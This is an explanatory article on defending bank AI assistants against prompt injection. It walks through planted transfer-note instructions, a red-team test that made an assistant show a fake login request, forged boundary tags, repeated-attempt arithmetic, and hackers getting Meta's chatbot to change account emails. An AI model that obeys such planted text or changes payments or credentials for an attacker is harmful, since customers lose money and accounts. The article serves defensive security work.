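# Securing a bank's AI customer-service assistant: masked account numbers, access checks at retrieval and human approval of payments

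## How a bank's AI assistant works and how it can fail

A bank's AI customer-service assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts in everyday language and, at some banks, also prepares payments or changes settings. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Here, "assistant" means the model together with the bank's written instructions to it, the tools it can use and the ordinary code that connects them.

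Several European banks now run AI assistants. bunq, an online bank in Amsterdam, launched Finn in 2023 to help users search their finances and find their way around the app. Finn can now also act for users when asked, and automation resolves over 80% of bunq's support tickets, according to *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, a customer story by Anthropic, which supplies bunq with a model. In March 2026, Starling Bank announced an assistant that sets up automatic transfers into savings and organises bill payments (*Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant*, 2026). Revolut (2026) followed within three weeks with one that can freeze a lost card.

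### The path of a message

For example, a customer's standing order (an instruction to pay the same sum on the same day each month) for 1,200 euros in rent might fail because the account holds only 1,140 euros on the due date. The customer's salary arrives a day later. The customer opens the app, asks the assistant why the payment failed, and then asks it to pay the landlord 1,200 euros now. The account's recent entries include an incoming transfer of two cents from a stranger. In the transfer's free-text note, the stranger has claimed that the landlord has changed banks and written an instruction to send the rent to an account number given in the note.

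Before asking anything, the customer logs in, which establishes who they are. This is authentication. Under a narrower definition from the US standards institute NIST, quoted by Digital Government Hub, the person "proves possession and control of one or more authenticators" that belong to an account. A login therefore shows that somebody holds the right phone or knows the right password, but not what that person intends. Authorisation is a separate decision about what the customer, and any software acting for them, may read or do. People hardly notice it on an ordinary banking screen because the programmer wrote the transaction list to fetch only the logged-in customer's accounts.

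The app then sends the question to the bank's servers, where code places it in a longer text that also includes the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model), a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.

The answer also depends on facts about the customer's account. Software supplies these through retrieval, which means fetching records or documents and adding them to the text the model processes before it answers. Some systems fetch the records in advance, while others fetch them when the model outputs a request. At bunq, investigating a single failed payment can require checking the card, the account, the balance and the transaction in a precise order. In the rent case, retrieval adds the list of recent transactions to the model's text, including the stranger's note.

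A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money itself. When a task requires either, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. For example, a tool call might name the transfer tool and give an amount of 1,200 euros and an account number. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its reply to the customer.

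Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) write this sequence as two equations in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, which are lightly simplified here. Given the system prompt S, the user's message U and the set of tools T, the model selects a tool F and its parameters p. Running the tool gives an output, O = F(p). The reply is R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O), where r is the step that selects the tool and ρ is the step that writes the answer. Gasmi and colleagues count all seven elements (S, U, T, F, p, O and R) as places where an attacker can interfere.

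The equations describe only one of the several rounds in a real conversation. The output of each round is added to the text the model uses to make its next choice. So a note that arrived while the assistant was looking into the standing order is still in that text when the customer asks to pay the landlord.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the bank's rules, the customer's question and the stranger's note on a two-cent transfer as one text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as the general design of current systems, which combine trusted instructions and other data in a single input. A bank clerk would know at once not to take orders from the note, but the model has no reliable way to distinguish it from legitimate instructions, and most of these assistants'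 security problems follow from that.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and that nothing in this operation separates instructions from data. A model first turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) explains that ordinary models use the same embedding for a fragment whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. The word "pay" therefore has the same embedding in the bank's rules as in a stranger's note, and the model can distinguish the two uses only from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* proposes a design that rotates the embeddings of data to make them different from those of instructions, and models with this design separated the two better. The weakness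 in present designs may therefore shrink in later ones.

Older software had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers mostly eliminated it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs that text as a command. David C argues that developers can't separate instructions from data this way in a language model. They can put markers around data or train the model to give priority to real instructions, and both make an attack harder, but David C thinks neither is likely to end the problem as parameterised queries ended SQL injection.

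Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the attacker hides it in data that the model will later read. The stranger's note is an indirect injection, like one that Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI assistants, used to test the assistant of a large European bank. Blue41 sent a transfer of €0.02 with a crafted description. When the recipient asked for recent transactions, the assistant fetched this one with the others, and its answer included a fake request to log in again. The phishing message appeared inside the bank's own app, where it could include details of genuine transactions. The bank already had filters, but the description, read in isolation, looked much like ordinary transaction text.

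How often such attacks work depends heavily on who is attacking and what counts as success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending a transfer cannot, but they also had to conceal the attack from the user. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average. Newer or larger models were not always safer in those tests. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

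Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for a bank, because transfers cost so little that an attacker can make many attempts. Suppose a transfer note works once in two hundred times. Sending it with two cents each to 10,000 customers who all go on to ask about their transactions would cost 200 euros and succeed about fifty times. This is a rough estimate, since rates from a contest may not apply to a bank.

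### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a compiler (a program that translates programmers' code) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler used that permission to overwrite the company's billing information.

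A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that is induced to use them by someone who lacks them. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, but could not specify which one it was using for each file. Extra checks on file names helped only briefly. Each new permission opened a security hole, each new restriction broke some legitimate program, and the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write a user's output only with a capability that the user had supplied.

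The assistant is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example. The bank lets it read records and prepare payments, the customer adds authority by logging in, and the stranger, who has no authority over the account, contributes text. Hardy's remedy also works here, but only in part. If every tool call runs with only the logged-in customer's rights, the stranger's note cannot open another customer's account. But the customer has the right to send 1,200 euros to anyone, so those rights also allow a rent payment to the wrong account number. The bank's older defences may not catch it either. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports the view of two industry leaders that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

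### Four harms and three causes

The failures that matter to a bank's customers fall into four kinds.

- **Exposure to a supplier or in logs.** Many banks rent their model from another company, so account data leaves the bank's own programs whenever the model reads it. Revolut states that its outside AI partners never store personal information, and Starling that all data stays within its own Google Cloud environment. Those are promises about storage and location, and the model still has to read the data. Logs are a second route. David C advises developers to consider recording the model's full input and output so that they can spot attacks, and such a record will contain whatever account numbers passed through.
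- **Exposure to another customer.** The assistant fetches the wrong person's record, or carries something over from an earlier conversation, and shows it to whoever is asking. This is cross-customer leakage.
- **A payment the customer did not want.** The rent goes to the stranger's account, or the right payee receives the wrong sum.
- **A change to account details.** No money moves at first. Somebody gets the assistant to replace the phone number or email address to which the bank sends its security codes, and the theft comes later. Hackers say they took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot for just such a change of email address, as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported.

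The fake login request in Blue41's test leads to the last two indirectly. The assistant itself moves no money, but a customer who believes the message hands over the login details a thief needs.

The causes need to be separated from the harms, because a defence against one cause can be useless against another. A malicious customer has logged in properly, so authentication doesn't stop them from typing a direct injection or simply asking for somebody else's balance. A malicious third party can attack without logging in, by planting instructions in material the assistant reads, such as transfer notes, uploaded documents, emails and the output of outside services. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, give the example of a travel assistant that uses a flight-search tool and receives a result whose note field contains an instruction to authorise a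 $500 payment to the attacker.

Honest error involves no attacker, so a filter that looks for attacks will not find it. Zhang and colleagues mention two sources: ambiguous requests that the model misreads, and memory that brings up sensitive data from earlier sessions. In the rent case, two saved payees with similar names would be enough to cause such an error.

People can also misunderstand an assistant that works as intended. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled on a bunq customer who had asked the bank's chatbot how to stop a suspicious direct debit. The chatbot suggested, among other things, moving the balance into savings. The customer did so, ran into a limit of two withdrawals a month, and went without full access to the money from 15 May to 1 August 2025. Kifid rejected the customer's claim for €8,159.66 because the chatbot had mentioned, directly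 after its suggestion, that two withdrawals remained that month, and because the customer had made their own decision to move the money. A bank that asks customers to confirm what an assistant proposes may be able to rely on the same reasoning, whether or not the customer understood the proposal.

### Four controls

Banks can place four controls along the path of a message.

1. Tokenisation replaces account numbers and other sensitive values with stand-ins before the model reads them, while a protected store, the token vault, keeps the real values.
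2. Retrieval-time authorisation checks, for each record, whether the logged-in customer may see it before the record enters the model's text.
3. Output validation examines a drafted reply for data that belongs to somebody else before the customer receives it.
4. Human approval holds back a payment or a change of account details until the customer or a member of staff has agreed to it.

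## The case for relying on the model: safety training and guardrail models

A bank can put all four controls in place without changing the language model. In another approach, the developer trains the model to ignore planted instructions, and a second model screens its input or output. Supporters argue that fixed rules can't handle everyday language and that models have become much harder to hijack. In *PIBench*, a test of AI agents that assess loan applications, Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) conclude that prompt injection is becoming "a narrow, well-bounded security problem".

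### What fixed rules miss

A fixed rule compares a message with patterns a programmer wrote in advance, but customers phrase their requests in more ways than any programmer can list. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the assistant at Malaysia's Ryt Bank, gives the example "tsfr 200 to bank acc", which a rule that looks for the word "transfer" would miss. A rule that looks for "pay" would catch another of the paper's examples, "pay people I owe", but also a question about why this month's pay came late.

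Keyword filters for attacks can also block harmless text and miss real attacks. PIBench includes harmless loan applications from firms called "Override Construction LLC" and "Injection Molding Specialists Inc.", and a filter that blocks "override" or "injection" would stop both. The same filter could miss one of the test's harder attacks, a forged report from an independent risk analyst, because the report contains no commands to the model. It gives a believable excuse for each bad sign in the application, for example that a court dismissed the bankruptcies.

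Rules outside the model also need something definite to check, such as an amount or a payee. The fake login request in Blue41's test involved neither. Code could remove every web link from the assistant's replies, but an attacker could give a phone number instead. Software has to interpret the text to notice that a bank wouldn't ask for a login in the middle of a transaction list, and language models interpret text far better than fixed rules do.

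### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. In a bank's assistant, the system prompt ranks first and the customer's messages second. The model should not follow instructions in text from tools, such as transaction notes, though it may use the facts in that text.

The training goes roughly like this:

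1. Software labels each part of the model's input as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool.
2. Developers write or generate many example conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one.
3. They set a target answer for each example. For planted text, the target is the answer the model would have given without the planted instruction. If a customer asks for recent transactions and one note contains an order to send the rent elsewhere, the target answer lists the transactions and makes no transfer.
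4. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the target answers more likely. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks while another program plants attacks. The model scores higher when it finishes the task without carrying out the attack.

The examples also have to include lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow. If a customer asks for answers in Polish and the bank has no rule against it, the assistant should answer in Polish. A model trained only on conflicts could learn to refuse too much.

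Some instructions in documents are also information that the customer wants the assistant to use. Suppose a customer uploads their landlord's invoice, which contains the line "Pay 1,200 euros to this account by the fifth", and asks the assistant to pay it. A forged invoice would contain the same line. Training can teach the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the customer's request, but it can't teach the model which account belongs to the landlord.

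An attacker can also pretend to have a higher rank ("Attackers claim priority", as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan put it in an essay quoted by Willison, 2025). Recent models still have some weakness here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model offered with two levels of safeguards), includes an audit of the model's general behaviour. The model accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 did. The audit didn't measure how often planted notes succeed, but a note that claims to come from the bank would exploit the same tendency.

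### Tagging untrusted text

A bank can make the ranking easier for the model by tagging untrusted text. The code that assembles the model's input wraps each piece of outside material, such as an uploaded file or a tool result, in tags that show where it begins and ends. The system prompt tells the model to treat everything between the tags as data, never as instructions. Tagging works with any model and requires no training.

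PIBench measured how much tags help. Roelofs and colleagues had 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assess loan applications that contained 53 different attacks. The attacks appeared in the opening message, form fields, file names, file contents and tool results. A defence succeeded if the agent rated the applicant as high risk, did not recommend approval and leaked no sensitive personal data. Each model faced the attacks with and without tags, and everything else stayed the same.

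Tags raised the defence's average success rate from 93.2% to 97.7%. For attacks in tool results, the closest match to a stranger's transfer note, it rose from 93.8% to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, from 72.7% to 91.8%. In one case, a bank statement contained tiny white text on a white background saying that the applicant's credit score of 520 was an error and the correct score was 740. Without tags, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the false score and recommended approval, but with them it ignored the hidden text and recommended denial.

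Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, stopped every attack when no tags were used. One of the five, GPT-5 Mini, stopped 98.2% of attacks when tags were used. The researchers also found no false alarms in 400 runs on harmless applications, with or without tags.

Taktile, which published PIBench, has a commercial interest in a good result because it sells underwriting software and the tagging in the test is its own. It does report that the more sophisticated attacks still succeeded in 4.3% of runs with tags, and that the remaining failures were mostly in uploaded documents. Tags may not help much against an attack like the forged analyst's report, because a model can correctly treat the report as data and still rely on it.

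A perfect score on PIBench is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each model had 220 runs and a model that fails 1% of the time would have at least a one-in-ten chance of passing all of them. Results also vary greatly between tests. GPT-5 stopped every attack in PIBench but did worse than average in INFUSE.

PIBench used attacks that Taktile's experts had written in advance, so its scores do not measure how well the tags work against an attacker who studies them and adapts. An attacker who knows what the tags look like could put a closing tag inside a transfer note, so that the rest of the note appears to come from the bank. Schneier and Raghavan make this objection to every such marker. Code can delete copies of the tag from incoming text or use a new random tag for each request. Either method deals with forged tags, but the model still has to follow the rule about what the tags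 mean. PIBench did include attacks that abuse tags and similar boundaries, and these were not clearly more successful than other methods.

### Guardrail models

A guardrail model is a second language model, or a smaller classifier, that screens text for the assistant's main model. Code sends it the customer's message with a list of forbidden categories, such as attempts to extract the system prompt or requests for other people's data. The guardrail model returns its verdict in a fixed format, because simple code can act on "true" or "false" but not on a paragraph of explanation. In Ryt AI's guardrail agent, for example, the verdict has fields for whether the message is safe, which category it violates and what to reply to the customer. Ordinary code reads the first field and, if the message is unsafe, sends the prepared reply without passing the message to the assistant.

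Chua and colleagues argue that a guardrail model classifies requests more accurately than keyword rules because it uses the meaning of a request and the messages before it. A customer might first ask the assistant to play a bank employee and, three messages later, ask the "employee" for a neighbour's balance. A guardrail model that is given the whole conversation can connect the two requests.

Screening the customer's messages doesn't catch a stranger's transfer note, because the note arrives through a tool. Anthropic therefore screens tool results in many of its products before the model acts on them. In Claude Code, its programming assistant, a second classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In the rent case, screening the tool results might flag the note. If it didn't, the second classifier might still block the transfer, since the customer never mentioned a new account number.

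Anthropic points out that an attack would have to defeat both checks. The benefit depends on how often they miss the same attacks. If each check misses 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when the misses are unrelated, and 5% do when both checks miss exactly the same attacks. Two language models with similar training could easily miss some of the same attacks.

A guardrail model is also open to prompt injection, because it has to process the attacker's text to judge it. Schneier and Raghavan write that separate models "double the attack surface", which seems too strong for a guardrail model that has no tools and can only return a verdict. An attacker who gets past it gets a message through to the assistant, which the message would have reached anyway if the bank had no guardrail model.

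### Injection results in system cards

The case also rests on improvements in the models themselves. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The figures below come from VentureBeat's reports on the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and, later, Opus 4.8. The safeguards are extra protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

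| Model and date of card | Task | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |
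| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Using a web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Using a web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |

A model's resistance to attack depends on the task as much as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a screen. The 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 comes from a different test, in a browser, so it doesn't show that the newer model was worse. The earlier Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% on the browser test.

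Later models did better. The Decoder reported that Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This benchmark is closer to a bank's concerns because its 37 scenarios, based on attacks from public competitions, include theft of private data and unintended financial transactions. In September, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on the same benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

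These rates are hard to compare with other developers' figures. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. Anthropic's rates also don't always describe a single model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and the injection tests of Fable 5.1 include this fallback. A bank that connects the model to its own tools and adds its own safeguards would need to measure its own rate.

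Resisting planted instructions is also a different skill from refusing a malicious user. When Anthropic compared models on coding and computer-use tasks without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow certain malicious instructions. So a bank can't assume that a model that scores well on injection tests will also refuse a logged-in customer who asks for somebody else's data.

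### Low rates and repeated attempts

The main objection to relying on the model is that even if attacks rarely succeed, an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

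A rate of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic. If attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark were independent, the 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, though. In the screen test of Opus 4.6, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to raise the success rate above 78.6%, and 200 would have raised it to nearly 100%. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy and almost every attempt failed in others. The formula can therefore overstate what an attacker gains by repeating similar attacks on one target. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises p.

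Even without retries, a low rate of successful injections can be expensive when the sums are large. Roelofs and colleagues consider a lender that handles 50,000 applications a year, with an average loan of $250,000. If injections changed 1% of the decisions from denial to approval, the lender would make 500 bad loans and could expect to lose roughly $8 million to $20 million.

Supporters of the model-based approach can reply that the bank controls how many attempts an attacker gets. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, yet it protects a bank card well enough because the card locks after a few wrong guesses. A bank could likewise lock a customer's access to the assistant after five suspicious messages. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with one account would then have about a 0.5% chance overall.

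The comparison with a PIN is imperfect because a cash machine detects every wrong PIN, while the bank can count a failed injection only if a guardrail model or some other check detects it. An attacker with 200 accounts also gets 1,000 attempts before all of them lock.

Transfer notes are harder to limit, because a stranger can send one note each to thousands of customers without reaching a per-customer limit. The bank would have to count suspicious notes by sender or look for similar wording across many accounts. It should also avoid locking the recipient's access, since anyone could then shut a customer out of the assistant with a two-cent transfer. An attacker can also open an account at the same bank and test notes on it, refining the wording before sending any to a victim.

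## The case for enforcing rules outside the model, or withholding the power to pay

An attacker who keeps rewording the instructions in a transfer note may eventually find a version that the model follows. The customer loses money only if the model's output alone can trigger a payment. Many security researchers therefore want banks to assume that some injections will succeed, treat the model as untrusted and let ordinary code decide what it may read and do. A stricter view is that the assistant should have no payment tool.

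### A check on every action

Security engineers call the code that enforces such rules a reference monitor. It checks each action against the rules before the action takes effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements that Anderson set for one in the 1970s. The monitor must check every action, so payments must have no other route to the bank's systems, such as an older service for call-centre staff. Nobody must be able to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to verify. Code that compares an account number with a short list can meet the last requirement, but a guardrail model can't, because nobody can work out what a language model would do with every possible input.

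Real monitors often have weaknesses. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents and concedes that an attacker can evade its text matching and that it is only partly tamper-proof.

The monitor's rules usually follow the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the rights it needs for its current task. To find out why a standing order failed, the assistant has to read the account, but it doesn't need the power to make payments. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this principle to define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that a request requires. They acknowledge that the software often doesn't know this set in advance.

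Their own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever the user or the agent prefers. It labels every agent, tool and database beforehand and records how information moves between them. Depending on the path the information took, it allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. SEAgent stopped every attack in the researchers' tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. A bank could use such a rule to ask the customer before any payment made after the assistant has read transfer notes. But the assistant reads transactions so often that the rule would interrupt a large share of payments. A more precise rule would have to track individual values, such as the payee's account number.

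### CaMeL and the landlord's account number

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tracks values in this way. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A planning model sees the customer's request but no untrusted records, and a reading model without tools processes the untrusted text. The planning model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter written in ordinary code runs it and makes the tool calls.

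For the rent, the planning model receives the customer's request to pay the landlord 1,200 euros and a description of the tools. It doesn't receive the transactions that the assistant fetched a minute earlier. Its plan might be:

```
payee = find_saved_payee("landlord")
send_money(to=payee, amount=1200)
```

The account number comes from the customer's list of saved payees, so the stranger's note plays no part in the payment.

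Now suppose the customer never saved the landlord as a payee. The plan might look for the account number in past transactions instead:

```
history = get_transactions()
payee = ask_reading_model("Which account gets the rent?", history)
send_money(to=payee, amount=1200)
```

The reading model does see the stranger's note, and if the note deceives it, it returns the stranger's account number. However, the interpreter attaches a tag to every value that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before it runs `send_money`, it checks the tags against the bank's rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for payments, which in simplified form is:

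send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)

The interpreter allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. The stranger's account number came from one, so the interpreter refuses the payment. Better wording wouldn't help the stranger, because the rule depends only on where the number came from.

The same rule also blocks the payment when the reading model finds the landlord's real account number. A bank could avoid blocking some of these payments by labelling each field separately, for instance by marking account numbers from the customer's past payments as trusted and every free-text note as untrusted.

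CaMeL applies its rules at each tool call, so a plan can fail partway. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planning model, which can try another plan, such as asking the customer for the account number. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) expresses doubt about analysing such plans in advance, because CaMeL writes them in a form of Python, a programming language with features that make the flow of information hard to predict. CaMeLoT relies on CaMeL's interpreter accepting only part of the language.

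As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, untrusted text can still affect which branch of a CaMeL plan runs, but it can't add a new one. If the plan is to pay the rent once the salary arrives, a note that imitates a salary payment could trigger the rent payment early, but the money would still go to the landlord.

The protection can also fail when a bank builds its assistant from several agents that give each other tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one agent to read a database, another to send messages and a third to coordinate them, and protected each with CaMeL. The coordinator put a summary of the database, including an attacker's text, into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9%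 of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel.

### FIDES and labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES also tracks where values come from, but the model can adjust its plan as it works. Every value has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. Anything derived from a trusted and an untrusted value is untrusted. If the customer and the landlord may both read one document and only the customer may read another, only the customer may read a summary of the two.

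The conversation also has a label. If the model read the stranger's note, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the rules would block every later payment. FIDES therefore replaces the text of the note with a placeholder. The model sees the date, the amount of two cents and the placeholder. It can use the placeholder in a reply, and code fills in the text afterwards.

Sometimes the model needs information from the hidden text. It can then query a second, isolated model and restrict the form of the answer. A bank might let the assistant act on a yes or no, since a single yes or no can't contain an account number.

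The strict rule in FIDES permits a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it and all the details in it are trusted. That would stop a payment to the account in the stranger's note. But Costa and colleagues tested payments under a looser rule that checked only the decision. Under that rule, the model could decide to pay the rent based on trusted information but take the payee from a hidden, untrusted value, so a bank would need the strict rule.

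They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none did once the rules applied. The ordinary agent was equally safe under the same rules but became much less useful, completing 37.5% of the banking tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 52.5% for FIDES.

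### Progent and written rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES both require a bank to rebuild its assistant, but Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fits between an existing assistant and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and the details in the call. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. For the rent, a policy might allow `send_money` only when the recipient is the landlord's saved account and the amount is 1,200 euros.

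No programmer could write such rules for every request, so a language model drafts them from the customer's message before it reads any records. As the assistant gathers more information, the model can propose changes. A solver, which is ordinary code that can prove statements about sets of possible calls, then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change would allow something new and needs approval. A stranger's note might lead the model to propose allowing a payment to a new account, but if the policy already names the landlord's account, that change can't take effect without approval.

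This protection depends on how strict the initial policy is. Suppose the first draft allows a payment of 1,200 euros to anyone. A misled model could then propose restricting payments to the stranger's account. Because this narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval. Progent lets an organisation add permanent rules that the drafted ones can't override, and a bank could use one to forbid payments to anyone outside the customer's saved payees.

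On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every request for wider permissions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so reviewers had little to do. Like the results for FIDES, these figures come from attacks that the benchmark's designers fixed in advance.

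### What the rules cost

People have to write the rules and the labels, and mistakes in either are easy to miss. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that writing Progent's policies by hand is error-prone, and *Agenra* (2026) points out that a monitor can't enforce a missing rule. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats a value as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. If the bank later added a message field to its transfers and nobody labelled it, strangers could use that field to reach the model.

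The labels can also be wrong from the start. These designs normally trust whatever the customer types. If a fraudster persuaded the customer to paste a message containing the fraudster's account number into the chat, the system would treat that number as part of the customer's own instruction.

Enforcing rules outside the model also prevents the assistant from doing some tasks that customers would find useful. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of banking tasks when no rules applied and nobody was attacking. FIDES completed 65.0% without its rules and 52.5% with them. Some failures happened because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. The rules also blocked many tasks, as intended, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

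A better model doesn't solve this problem. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks under the rules. The researchers classify the same share of banking tasks as ones in which the agent can choose its steps without looking at what the tools return. The same problem would arise when a customer pays the landlord's invoice in a bank's app. A rule that never takes a payee from an uploaded document blocks the real invoice as well as the forged one, so the customer has to type in the account number.

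How much useful work is lost depends on the design and the tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of all AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that its models processed almost three times as much text. When *INFUSE* adapted Progent to agents that run commands on a computer, useful work fell by 64–75% on three of the four models for which it measured this. A gate modelled on CaMeL reduced useful work by less but hardly changed the attack success rate. *INFUSE* says these findings apply only to its own adaptations. Banks may also have an easier task, since a transfer has a payee and an amount to check, while a computer command can do almost anything.

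*Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. It proposes a monitor that can also hold an action and release it later, which gives a bank time to check with the customer.

The designs also permit some wrong actions. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that supplies a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rules. If a thief had already changed the landlord's details in the customer's saved payees, all the rules described so far would allow the rent to go to the thief. The assistant could also choose the wrong one of two saved payees with similar names. Or it could pay the rent just before the bank retries the failed standing order, and the landlord would be paid twice, receiving 2,400 euros.

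Checking whether a payment is plausible would catch some of these errors. *ConfGuard* (2026) does a similar check in industrial maintenance by comparing the values an agent uses with a physical model of the machine. A bank could compare each payment with the customer's earlier ones and hold back a second rent payment in the same week.

Rules on tool calls do not protect against harm in the assistant's reply, such as the fake login request in Blue41's test. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop such attacks.

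### An assistant that cannot pay

If the assistant has no payment tool, nobody has to write rules for its payments. The bank's servers have to enforce this restriction by rejecting every payment request from the assistant's software, because an injection could override an instruction in the system prompt. Rejecting every request is easy to verify and doesn't depend on labels. A stranger can't make the assistant pay, however many notes they send. The restriction also prevents accidental errors, such as a payment to the wrong saved payee.

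The same argument applies to changing account details. If Meta's support chatbot had only been able to explain how to change an email address, it would not have helped the hackers who say they took over Instagram accounts.

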